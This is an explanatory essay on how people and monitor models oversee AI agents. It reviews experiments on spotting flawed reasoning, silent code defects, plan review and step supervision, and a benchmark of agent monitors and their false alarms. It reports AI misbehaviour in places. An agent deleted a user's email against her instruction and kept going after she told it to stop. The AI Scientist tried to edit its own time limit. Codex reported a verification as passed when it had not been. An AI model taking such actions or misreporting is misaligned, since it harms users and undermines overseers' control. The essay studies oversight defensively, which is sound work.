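Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that the researchers had not altered. They found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations they examined from six AI models. People who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as people who had seen sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. Those who spotted the error gave it an average of 1.99.

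A second model could look for missing steps, but how well it does depends heavily on its instructions. A model told only to look for errors found 31% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. When the instructions listed the types of error, the model found 79% with the same false-alarm rate. When told to look specifically for omissions, it found 90% but also flagged half of the sound explanations.

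Wording also affected how often people reported errors. They did so in 40.5% of explanations with confident phrases such as "without doubt" and 50.4% of those with cautious phrases such as "might". Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording discourages scrutiny. However, these averages appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the difference may be due to fewer false alarms.

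Moral judgments are an unusual test because people can reasonably disagree about the answer. Some readers may also have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to mention. Deciding which omissions matter is easier with a factual task, such as finding a ticket price.

### From finished answers to agent runs

In these experiments, people read short, finished pieces of reasoning and had no other task. An agent's user may be working on something else when a few lines of reasoning appear between two tool calls, and has to decide whether to interrupt before the next action. None of the experiments measured whether people would make that decision in time. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study also had more reason to be suspicious than most users do, because a high share of the answers were wrong.

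In an agent run, the user can compare the reasoning with outside evidence, which Palod and colleagues deliberately prevented by choosing problems their participants couldn't check. A parent who reads "The ticket page has no youth price" can open the page or look up the price elsewhere. The line can't replace the page as evidence, but it shows the parent where to look, which is useful even if they don't know whether the rest of the trace is faithful.

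Developers could therefore test their summaries by collecting traces in which an agent admits to a guess, a failed search or a departure from the user's instructions, and counting how often the summary keeps the admission. This test needs no human participants and would be more informative about oversight than measuring whether readers find the summary clear.

Arguments for and against could also help when an agent is about to do something expensive or hard to reverse. Before it bought the aquarium passes, the screen might show this:

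| For buying the passes | Against |
|---|---|
| They cost $140 less than daily tickets for four visits | The youth price is an estimate |
| The family plans to go four times this year | Daily prices vary, and the agent assumed that the family lives outside Washington State |

The right-hand column gives much the same information as a list of assumptions, but it also gives reasons the user might not want to go ahead. The model still has to detect the gaps, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that it will often need specific instructions to do so. It will also produce objections to almost any action if a developer tells it to. Users who see weak objections to every purchase may learn to ignore them, as people seem to do with permission prompts, so developers should probably save this display for a few important decisions.

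## Programmers checking code with hidden defects

Programmers have an advantage over people who can only read an agent's reasoning, because they can run the code and see what it does. *Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews with everyday users of AI and an experiment on how well programmers use this advantage. In the experiment, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes gave them defective code. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the automatic checks had missed.

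### Six tasks, two of them with a silent defect

Each participant asked the agent to write six short Python functions, such as one that totals members' bills and one that builds a waiting list. The agent edited the file directly. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They could hand over a function only after it passed the pre-merge checks, a set of hidden tests. Participants were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

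The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained why. Each of the two rounds contained one task of each kind, and participants saw their results between rounds.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in round one and 18 of 35 in round two. Round one is probably closer to ordinary work, because many participants learned from their results afterwards that they had missed something. One said this made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Greater readiness to object can't fully explain the improvement, because participants had to repair the defect to succeed. But the paper doesn't report how often they needlessly rewrote correct code, so it's unclear how much unnecessary work their suspicion caused.

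Beginners resolved about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### A billing function that ignores refunds

In the billing task, an approved charge should add to a member's total, a refund should reduce it, and a cancelled charge should have no effect. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations. In simplified form, it did this:

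```python
for item in charges:
    if item.status == "approved":
        totals[item.member] += item.amount
```

The code lacks a branch that subtracts refunds. Whether a test exposes this depends entirely on what the tester puts in:

| Test for one member | Correct total | Agent's total | Reveals the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two approved charges, $50 and $20 | $70 | $70 | No |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 | No |
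| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 | Yes |

The test with a cancelled charge is a sensible one, because it covers a real requirement, but it can't reveal this defect. A test is diagnostic for a defect if its result depends on whether the defect is there. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the code mishandles refunds, and let m be the chance that code with that defect passes a given test. If correct code always passes, then after a pass

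P(defect | pass) = 0.2 × m / (0.2 × m + 0.8)

For the two tests without a refund, m is 1, so passing them leaves the chance of a defect at 20%, as would passing ten more like them. For the refund test, m is 0, so a single pass rules the defect out.

The tester also has to know that $0 is the right answer. If the agent that misread the requirement also writes the test, the test may expect $50. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites evidence that models write less accurate tests when their instructions contain incorrect code. The developer in that case study used a good remedy, deliberately recreating a failure to confirm that the test caught it. For the billing function, the tester could remove the refund branch from a correct version and check that the test then fails.

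Nine of the 12 people who had a silent defect in the billing task resolved it, the highest rate of the six tasks. Only one in 12 did so in the task about merging overlapping classes in the same room. The agent had written "earlier than or equal to" instead of "earlier than", so its code merged a class that ended at 10:00 with one that began at 10:00. Only a test with two back-to-back classes would reveal the defect.

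### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

*Looks Fine to Me* separates three things that researchers and employers could easily confuse:

| Kind of oversight | Meaning | Result in the silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | In 34 of 43 misses, confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Behavioural | What they visibly did to check | In 65 of 71 tasks, they did more than run the required checks |
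| Effective | Whether they found and fixed the defect | In 28 of 71 tasks, they did |

Programmers' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a defect. In round one it averaged 4.30 when they resolved the defect and 4.12 when they missed it, and seeing their results afterwards did not make their confidence significantly more accurate in round two. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. It might therefore be more useful for an interface to ask users whether they checked a result as carefully as usual than to ask how sure they are.

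The visible checking shows where most attempts failed:

| Stage reached | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved it (including one per round by another route) | 10 | 18 |

About 92% of people did some extra checking in each round, yet the share who succeeded nearly doubled. Much of the ineffective checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five tasks, people had output on the screen that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In the billing task, for example, this output could be a $50 total that the tester never compared with the refund.

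Time spent on a task is a better sign than confidence that someone resolved the defect, but it isn't reliable. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Part of that gap must come from repairing and retesting the code. Participants also spent longer on the class timetable (8.7 minutes on average) than on billing (6.1 minutes), yet did far worse on the timetable.

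Keystroke rates and cursor movements did not distinguish success from failure. When people resolved a defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. During that time, they may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. Software that counted clicks and edits as a sign of good oversight would not detect this difference. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs either.

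### After a visible failure

A visible defect made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the two. Research on complacency would predict this, because a success gives people a reason to stop checking.

The result is suggestive at best. The group with the intervening task had only six people, and some tasks' defects were far harder to find than others', although the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it, so failures brought no overall benefit. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because 40% of 35 tasks is 14 successes, but the two groups' successes, 12 and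 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 2 in 11.

### A display full of successful steps

The experiment did not vary how much of the agent's work people saw, so it can't show whether a step display would have helped them. It does show what such a display might contain when the code is wrong. For the billing task, a user might see:

```
Read the billing requirements
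Edited billing.py
Ran the example: passed
Ran the pre-merge checks: passed
```

Every line in the stream is accurate, but none mentions refunds. Showing the changed code would reveal the defect only as a missing line of code. A more detailed stream would help only if it included something diagnostic, and ten more passes from similar tests would add no information about refunds.

The ticks could easily make people check less. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* ran the tests and the pre-merge check and, when both passed, "assumed the solution was correct". Professional developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also often treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, and one said test results were easier to review than the code. These developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the developers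 gave it small tasks that finished quickly.

Reviewing tests instead of code makes sense only if people can tell good tests from bad ones. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests often shift verification work instead of reducing it, because users then have to check whether the tests capture what they wanted. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues gave 86 Python programmers a similar task, judging assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a result, such as "the list is sorted and contains no duplicates". Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, a d′ of about 0.6. They were about equally confident in both cases. Rejecting an incorrect assertion took them 123 seconds on average, while accepting one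 took 97.

Plain-English explanations did not help. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with no explanation. A progress message such as "tests confirm that billing works" also leaves out a great deal.

A more useful message would describe what the checks covered, for example "Tested approved and cancelled charges. No test includes a refund." *Looks Fine to Me* recommends that future systems highlight untested requirements, but does not evaluate the idea. The display should also show how many checks were supposed to run. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, one report calculated its pass rate only from checks that produced a result, so it left out any that never ran.

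### Can a second model find what the checks missed?

The software has to detect the gap before it can write "No test includes a refund". Many teams already use a second model to review an agent's code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude models on 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed a benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a comparison with the official fix. The reviewing models could write and run their own tests.

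The strongest model accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. No model accepted fewer at any setting. Most of the strongest model's added rejections at high effort named the actual defect, so models can produce better evidence with more effort. The 45% may exaggerate the problem, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

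*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* asks more of the second model, which it calls a monitor. The monitor has to find consequential choices that the agent did not bring to the user's attention and point to the evidence for them. The paper's benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

| Part | What the researchers did | What the monitor must find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted about five requirements from a program's documentation | Behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer specifies |
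| SilentSwap | Made five changes to a program's behaviour that its existing tests do not detect | Each change and the code responsible |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut off a real coding session just before the user objected to something | The agent's choice, with one or two pieces of evidence |

SilentSwap is the closest to the billing task. For each of its 500 changes, the researchers wrote a diagnostic test that the original program passes and the changed program fails. The sessions in FeedbackTrace come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users. That study found that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that people typically catch errors only when they inspect the output.

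The researchers tested eight models, first with the original material and then with a tool called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, an ordinary program that reorganises the record without using a model. For a coding session, it places each request beside the agent's actions in response and what the agent then reported. A monitor can therefore see a promise and the corresponding action together, even if they were hundreds of lines apart in the original.

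On SilentSwap, the best score for describing the changes was 0.73 out of 1 with the tool and 0.69 without it. These are good scores, because a monitor got 1 for describing all five changes correctly, 0.5 for four and 0 for fewer. Real sessions were harder. The best score for naming the right choice was 0.52 with the tool and 0.51 without it, and each monitor cited some of the reference evidence in at most 61% of sessions.

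### False alarms in real sessions

These scores are inflated because the monitors' instructions stated that each session contained a choice worth raising, or that each program contained exactly five changes. A monitor in a real product would also see sessions with nothing to report, so the researchers gave three of the models 50 sessions that warranted an alert and 50 that did not. The last column, d′, is calculated from the published rates.

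| Monitor | Input | Alerts when warranted | Alerts when not warranted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original record | 90% | 88% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | With the tool | 94% | 84% | 0.56 |
| Kimi K3 | Original record | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | With the tool | 58% | 30% | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | Original record | 46% | 36% | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 | With the tool | 54% | 16% | 1.09 |

With the original record, the monitors could barely tell the two kinds of session apart, and Luna raised an alert in almost every session. The tool helped all three models tell them apart. This improvement is stronger evidence for the tool than the small gain in naming the right choice, although each percentage comes from only 50 sessions. If problems were uncommon, even GLM-5.3 with the tool would raise mostly false alarms. For example, if 10 of 100 sessions warranted an alert, it would raise about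 five correct alerts and 14 false ones.

The monitors failed in some of the same ways as people. In roughly three quarters of the cases where they failed to locate a SilentSwap change, they already had the relevant code, much as some programmers had the revealing output but misread it. The monitors also did worse on longer records. With the original record, three of them cited the right evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions but 42% of the longest third.

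FeedbackTrace is also limited because all its examples come from choices that a user noticed and objected to. It can't measure how well monitors find choices that the user never noticed, which is where a monitor would be most valuable.

### Did the monitors help users?

AgentMonBench did not test whether users themselves detect more problems. The closest test in the paper had OpenAI's Codex agent do five research tasks, once without a review based on the tool and once with it. In one task, Codex had to verify that some software could connect to an outside service. All four checks passed, but only because the software had reused a saved response and never contacted the service. Codex reported that the verification had passed when it worked without the review, but with the review it told the user that the live connection remained unverified.

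That disclosure would be valuable, since showing the user the four passing checks would have given no hint of the problem. In all five tasks, the agent disclosed an issue when the review was used that it had not properly raised without the review. But the researchers chose tasks with known problems and ran each version only once, so the results don't show how often the review would help or how often it would interrupt needlessly.

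They also don't show what people would do with the disclosures. Zhang and colleagues did measure this for web agents, and found that better-organised evidence made people faster and more confident but not reliably more accurate. A programmer who misreads a revealing test result might also read "No test includes a refund" and move on. A message that also gave the consequence, such as "A member who is charged $50 and then refunded still owes $50", would probably be harder to ignore.

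## Reviewing the plan first or supervising each step

A programmer can still add a missing refund branch to finished code, but someone whose agent has booked the wrong flight may have lost the fare. For tasks like booking flights, users need to step in earlier, either by reviewing the plan before the agent starts or by supervising its steps. Passi and Singh distinguish agents from other systems by their ability to turn a plain-language goal into a plan and to act on that plan through other software. An agent can do one of these well and still fail at the other.

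### What one flight booking reveals, and when

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested an agent on everyday tasks. In one, the user has an important meeting next Wednesday and wants to fly from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and back tomorrow night. Shortened, the agent's plan was:

```
1. Search for a morning flight to Amsterdam tomorrow
   and select a suitable one
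2. Book the outbound flight
3. Search for an evening flight to London tomorrow
   and select a suitable one
4. Book the return flight
```

A careful reader could notice that the flights match the meeting only if tomorrow is Wednesday, and that the agent buys the outbound ticket before looking for a return flight. If tomorrow evening's flights are full, the user will have paid for an outbound flight with no return. He et al. rated this plan as perfect because it covers everything in the request, but a cautious traveller would swap steps 2 and 3.

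Other choices appear only when the agent acts. The plan doesn't define a "suitable" flight, and the agent booked economy class, which neither the request nor the plan mentioned. The table adds two invented problems.

| Problem | In the plan | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| The flights are on the wrong day | Visible in the dates | Visible in the first search |
| The agent pays for one flight before finding the other | Visible in the order of the steps | Easy to miss until the return search finds nothing |
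| The agent assumes economy class | Not visible | Visible in the booking's inputs |
| The agent clicks on the 6 a.m. flight instead of the 9 a.m. one | Not visible | Visible |
| The page of evening flights fails to load | Not visible | Visible |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the user a plan before any consequential action, and asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's usual scope. For this booking, the traveller would read the plan once and then confirm two payments, each with the flight's time, class and price on the screen. That seems sensible, provided people notice problems at both points.

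### An experiment with editable plans and actions

He and colleagues recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed an attention check or produced too many poor plans. The agent was built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. Everyone did the same six tasks in a simulated environment. One group could edit the agent's plans, another could supervise its actions, a third could do both, and the last could do neither.

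People editing a plan could rewrite, add, delete or split its steps. People supervising the actions saw each one on a card before the agent carried it out. They could approve it, send feedback, or choose another action and fill in the details themselves. Nobody could return to the plan once the run had started. Participants earned a bonus of £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

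The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. The last four columns show the share of correct results.

| Task | Main problem | No involvement | Supervised actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Plan puts both trades in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Plan doesn't look up the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
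| Book a television repair | Plan ends with a step that no tool can carry out | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book the flights | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Agent picks the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involvement made no reliable difference to the average. It did help in two tasks, and these show why the timing matters.

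In the currency task, the software turned each main step of the plan into a single action, so the agent made the first trade and skipped the second. People who only supervised the actions could not fix this because they had no way to add a step. Some of those who could edit the plan split the step in two, but most did not.

The Japan trip had a correct plan, in which the agent would ask the user to select an itinerary. Instead, the agent itself selected one that conflicted with the request. Editing the plan didn't help. Supervising the agent's actions raised the success rate from about 5% to only 23%, even though the agent had shown people its choice and waited for their approval.

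In the other tasks too, the agent failed in 235 of the 717 runs where it had a perfect plan. Nearly all of these failures happened because the agent got a detail of an action wrong or could not produce a valid action. Current models would surely make fewer such mistakes, but they still have to fill in details that the plan leaves open.

### Why a flawed plan looks trustworthy

Before each run, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The published figures for the two groups that couldn't edit plans imply that people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. If distrusting a flawed plan is a hit and distrusting a correct one is a false alarm, both rates are about 13% and d′ is zero, meaning that participants did not distinguish flawed plans from correct ones. More of them trusted the flawed repair plan (94%) than the correct plan for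 Japan (81%).

The repair plan shows how this can happen. Its last step, sending the user the reservation number and the repair company's contact details, sounds helpful, but the agent had no tool for sending messages. When it reached that step in the researchers' example, it submitted the repair request a second time. A reader could have predicted trouble only by comparing the plan with the list of available actions, which the interface showed if they clicked a button. The currency plan also looks fine to anyone who has forgotten the tutorial's rule of one action per step.

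He and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to the plans' plausibility. The plans all had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

The trust measure is somewhat unfair to participants, however. It counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, but the agent completed that task correctly in 78% of runs without help, so anyone who expected a correct outcome was usually right. It also counts trust in the Japan plan as correct, although the agent almost always failed at that task when nobody supervised it. Participants judged the quality of the plans poorly, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were poor at predicting outcomes.

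Editing can also damage a good plan. In the alarm task, the user wanted a 7:30 alarm every weekday morning except Thursday, when they wanted one at 8:00 in the evening. The agent planned to set the weekday alarm, cancel it for Thursday, and then set the evening one. Someone might delete the second step because they think the third makes it unnecessary, which would leave both alarms on for Thursday. When people could edit the plan and the agent then ran without supervision, the success rate fell from 95% to 75%.

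Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have been deleting steps to simplify the plans. But a step that looks redundant to a reader can still be necessary for the software.

Editing and supervising also took more mental effort and made people less confident. The group with no involvement was the most confident, though its results were about average. Lower confidence may have been an improvement, given how often the agent failed, but it didn't help people judge the outcome. Depending on the group, only 28% to 42% correctly judged whether the agent had got the Japan trip right.

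He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user edits the plan. Someone editing the currency plan would then see two trades in the text but only one in the list of actions. They also suggest simulating the plan first, so the user can decide whether to change it. Both ideas address the main weakness of plan review, that people have to guess what the agent will do with each sentence.

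### Fewer problems without better corrections

Reviewing plans looks more useful in a study with real websites. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise an agent that operates software through its graphical interface. The researchers compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how the user and agent divided the work and how closely the user was involved.

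Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies that used a plan. But these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as strongly once such an action became visible.

Two probabilities determine how often a problem remains:

P(problem remains) = P(problem occurs) × (1 − P(user corrects it | it occurs))

Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 40 of 100 runs without a plan and in 24 with one, and users correct a quarter of these actions in both cases. The problem then remains in 30 runs without a plan and 18 with one. To reach 18 without a plan, users would have to correct 55% of the problematic actions instead of 25%. Research on people who watch automation suggests that this would be much harder than preventing the problems.

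This result seems to conflict with that of He and colleagues, whose participants gained nothing on average from editing plans, but the two studies tested different things. In the earlier experiment, the agent worked from a plan in all four groups, so the comparison measured the effect of letting people edit it. Chen and colleagues compared strategies that used a plan with strategies that did not. Planning may help mainly because it settles ambiguities early, or because an agent that follows an explicit plan strays less. If so, some of the benefit would remain even when the user barely reads the plan.

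People's comments in the same study suggest that corrections lagged behind because people who could intervene still had to recognise, while the agent was working, when their judgment was needed. On a flight website, for example, a box that adds travel insurance can look like just another form field. A pause would give the user time to notice it, but most people in Anthropic's test approved a dangerous command even when the agent stopped and asked.

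None of the four strategies was best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context. Chen and colleagues conclude that supervision should aim to bring the critical decisions to the user's attention in time to act, rather than to maximise human involvement.

### A spreadsheet agent that waits at each decision

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* introduces Pista, an agent designed with this aim. Pista works inside Microsoft Excel and lets people inspect and change its decisions as it makes them. It is the strongest case for supervising an agent's steps, although some of its benefits are better supported than others.

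The researchers first gave eight people a simpler prototype that paused after every step. Participants liked following the work, but found very small steps disruptive and large ones hard to check. They were also reluctant to make changes because they couldn't predict how a correction would affect later steps.

Pista therefore pauses only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. A session goes like this:

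1. Before it starts, Pista shows its planned actions and an editable list of decisions, such as how to treat missing values.
2. At each pause, it explains what it did and why. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula and the data it uses, without having to look through 500 highlighted cells.
3. The user can ask a question, continue, or correct that step alone.
4. If the correction affects later steps, Pista creates a new branch and works them out again. It keeps the original version so that the user can compare the two.

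Under the same rule, the agent booking the flight would pause when it chose a flight and before it paid, but it could load pages and fill in the traveller's name without stopping.

Sixteen people then did one financial task with Pista and another with an ordinary agent, which changed the spreadsheet directly and summarised its work at the end. Each task had five requirements.

| Measure | Ordinary agent | Pista |
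|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Issues detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Average length of a prompt, in words | 27.6 | 12.9 |
| Points covered when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

People understood the work better with Pista. When they explained what the agent had done, they described more of its steps, formulas and reasons. They also felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result.

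Pista also made corrections easier. With the ordinary agent, many participants hesitated to ask for a change because the agent might redo everything and break the spreadsheet. With Pista, they could name the rows they wanted to change and leave the rest alone, which is why their prompts were less than half as long. Fifteen of the 16 participants used the branches. Easier corrections are valuable for oversight because a user who notices an error may still leave it if fixing it seems risky.

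The claim about finding errors is much weaker. According to the paper, users detected errors that a review after the run "would have failed to surface". Across the 16 sessions, the averages amount to totals of about 34 issues with Pista and 28 with the ordinary agent. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, and the count includes issues that the software itself flagged. The paper also doesn't give the number of issues there were to find in each condition, so the share that people missed is unknown.

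The stronger claim comes mainly from participants' remarks. Five said Pista had shown them discrepancies they would have missed entirely. But they were talking about the list of decisions that appears before the run, so their remarks are better evidence for reviewing assumptions in advance than for supervising the steps. Another participant said the explanation of a step drew their attention to a formatting decision they wouldn't have thought to check. That fits the claim, but people can't reliably know what they would have found in a review they never did.

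A more basic problem with the comparison is that Pista showed its work earlier than the ordinary agent and also showed more of it, including explanations and formulas. If people did find more errors, either difference could be the reason. A fairer test would give a third group the finished spreadsheet with all of Pista's explanations and formulas, and as much time to read them as the other groups had. If that group found as many errors as Pista's users, users could let the agent finish and review its decisions afterwards. Pausing would then be worthwhile mainly for actions that are hard to undo.

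Participants trusted Pista more, and one said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. The researchers regard this trust as justified because people could inspect each step. But people met only 53% of the requirements with Pista, compared with 50% without it, and such a small improvement in the finished work gives little reason to check less. Each task was meant to take no more than 15 minutes, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

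Pista also differs from a stream of progress messages because it waits for the user before continuing, as the agent in He and colleagues' experiment did when people supervised its actions. The results therefore support displays that stop at important decisions, but provide little evidence about displays that only report those decisions.

### How developers divide the work

Outside experiments, people choose when to pay attention. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described four forms of oversight, the last two of which the researchers call real-time monitoring and post hoc review.

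| Form | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control: setting limits before giving the agent a task | A list of things the agent must never delete | Developers feel they have little control over how the agent works |
| Co-planning: working out the approach with the agent | Drafting a specification or dividing the task into small pieces | It is hard to know how much detail the agent needs |
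| Live monitoring | Skimming the action log and stopping the agent | Corrections during the run often fail |
| Post-run review | Reading the changed code and running tests | Developers struggle to understand code they didn't write, and each fix needs another review |

A priori control has an advantage over the other three, because a limit keeps working when nobody is watching. In the flight booking example, the traveller could give the agent a payment card with a low spending limit. But a limit covers only the failures someone has thought of. Some developers in the study spent a long time on these settings, while others kept the defaults.

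Developers put a lot of effort into planning with the agent, because changing a design is easier than changing finished code. They question the agent's choices, ask for revisions and sometimes write the most important lines of code themselves. They also break work into small pieces so that the agent makes fewer decisions alone. One developer learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision, then forgot it hours later and made a different one, a problem that approving a plan at the start of a long run does not prevent.

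This habit of revising plans helps explain why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be right, but a developer may reject a plan just to ask for a better draft or add a requirement they forgot to mention. Such steering is useful even when the plan contained no error.

A plan also combines many decisions, which gives the user more to object to. Suppose that users object to 3% of individual decisions, whether they meet them in a plan or in a permission prompt, and that they reject any plan with at least one objectionable decision. If the objections are independent, the share of plans with 16 decisions that they reject is

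1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

So the gap could arise even if people examined each decision in a plan no more carefully than they examine a permission prompt. This is only an illustration, because real decisions differ in importance and most prompts concern routine commands. To find out whether plan review catches errors, Anthropic would need to report how many rejected plans were flawed and how many flawed plans users accepted.

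Plan review is a good time to object. The agent hasn't changed anything yet, so the user loses only the time spent on a new draft.

Problems arise when people treat the approved plan as a record of what the agent did. Several of the developers relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed finished work, assuming the agent had followed it. One said, "I just look at the plan," and didn't care what the agent did in between. The results from He et al. are strong evidence against this shortcut, since a third of the runs with a perfect plan failed. A reviewer who read only the plan for the Japan trip would have believed that the user had chosen the itinerary.

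The interviews are limited evidence. They took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers were experienced and mostly gave their agents small tasks, so people who delegate longer tasks may divide their attention differently.

The developers' experience of correcting agents during a run still matters because it concerns what happens after a person notices a problem. One developer found that an agent doesn't recover when it receives missing context halfway through, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting works for code, which a programmer can throw away, but a traveller who stops an agent after it has bought the outbound ticket may still have to pay for the flight.

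## An inbox deletion that the user saw but could not stop

A user can know exactly what an agent is doing wrong and still fail to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, watched on her phone as an agent deleted email from her inbox without her approval. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut the agent down.

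### What appeared on the phone

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a chat app. Its website lists "Clears your inbox" first among its uses (Fortune, 2026). Yue had tried it on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

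Yue explained, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces with a screenshot, that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run grows too long, compaction replaces the earlier text with a shorter version. Yue said her instruction to wait was lost when this happened.

OpenClaw's commands appeared in the chat as the agent worked. The model had written comments in plain English among them, so Yue could follow along without needing to understand the code. One comment described a plan to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" apart from messages on a list to keep. Another read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

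Four of the five conditions for preventing harm therefore held. The error left a sign, the sign reached the screen, and Yue looked at it and recognised the problem. The fifth failed because she couldn't stop the agent in time. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it didn't stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

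### Why the messages did not stop the run

OpenClaw already had a stop command that did not depend on the model, and Yue's messages almost triggered it. The software itself ended the run if a user's entire message was one of certain words. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the record of a later code change, those words were "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt".

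| Time | Yue's message | On the stop list then | On the list now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The single word "stop" would probably have ended the run. When Yue added "don't do anything", she made her meaning clearer to a person, but the message no longer matched the list. (Even the right word might not have been enough if the deletions were running as a background process, which OpenClaw's users have to end separately.)

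OpenClaw sends the model any message that isn't on the list. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the model receives these messages only after its current tool calls finish. Other settings hold them until the run ends, and earlier versions appear to have done this by default. If Yue's version did, the model could not have received any of her messages while it was deleting her email. If the messages did reach the model, it did not act on them.

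OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list in version 2026.2.24, just after the incident, and its release notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example. The current list in OpenClaw's *FAQ* covers all three of Yue's orders. But the software still compares the whole message with the list, so "Stop deleting my emails" would go to the model as ordinary text. Users can also choose a setting that ends the run whenever a new message arrives. With that setting, Yue's first question would have ended the run, but so would any harmless clarification.

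### Asking the model and stopping the software

Yue's original instruction to wait was also only a request to the model. Yan cites the incident to argue that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. An enforced limit would give OpenClaw permission to read the inbox but not to delete anything. Compaction could not remove that limit, because it would be in the email account's settings and not in the text the model reads. After the incident, the agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but nothing enforced that promise either.

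A limit does not constrain an agent that can change it. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, in which its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

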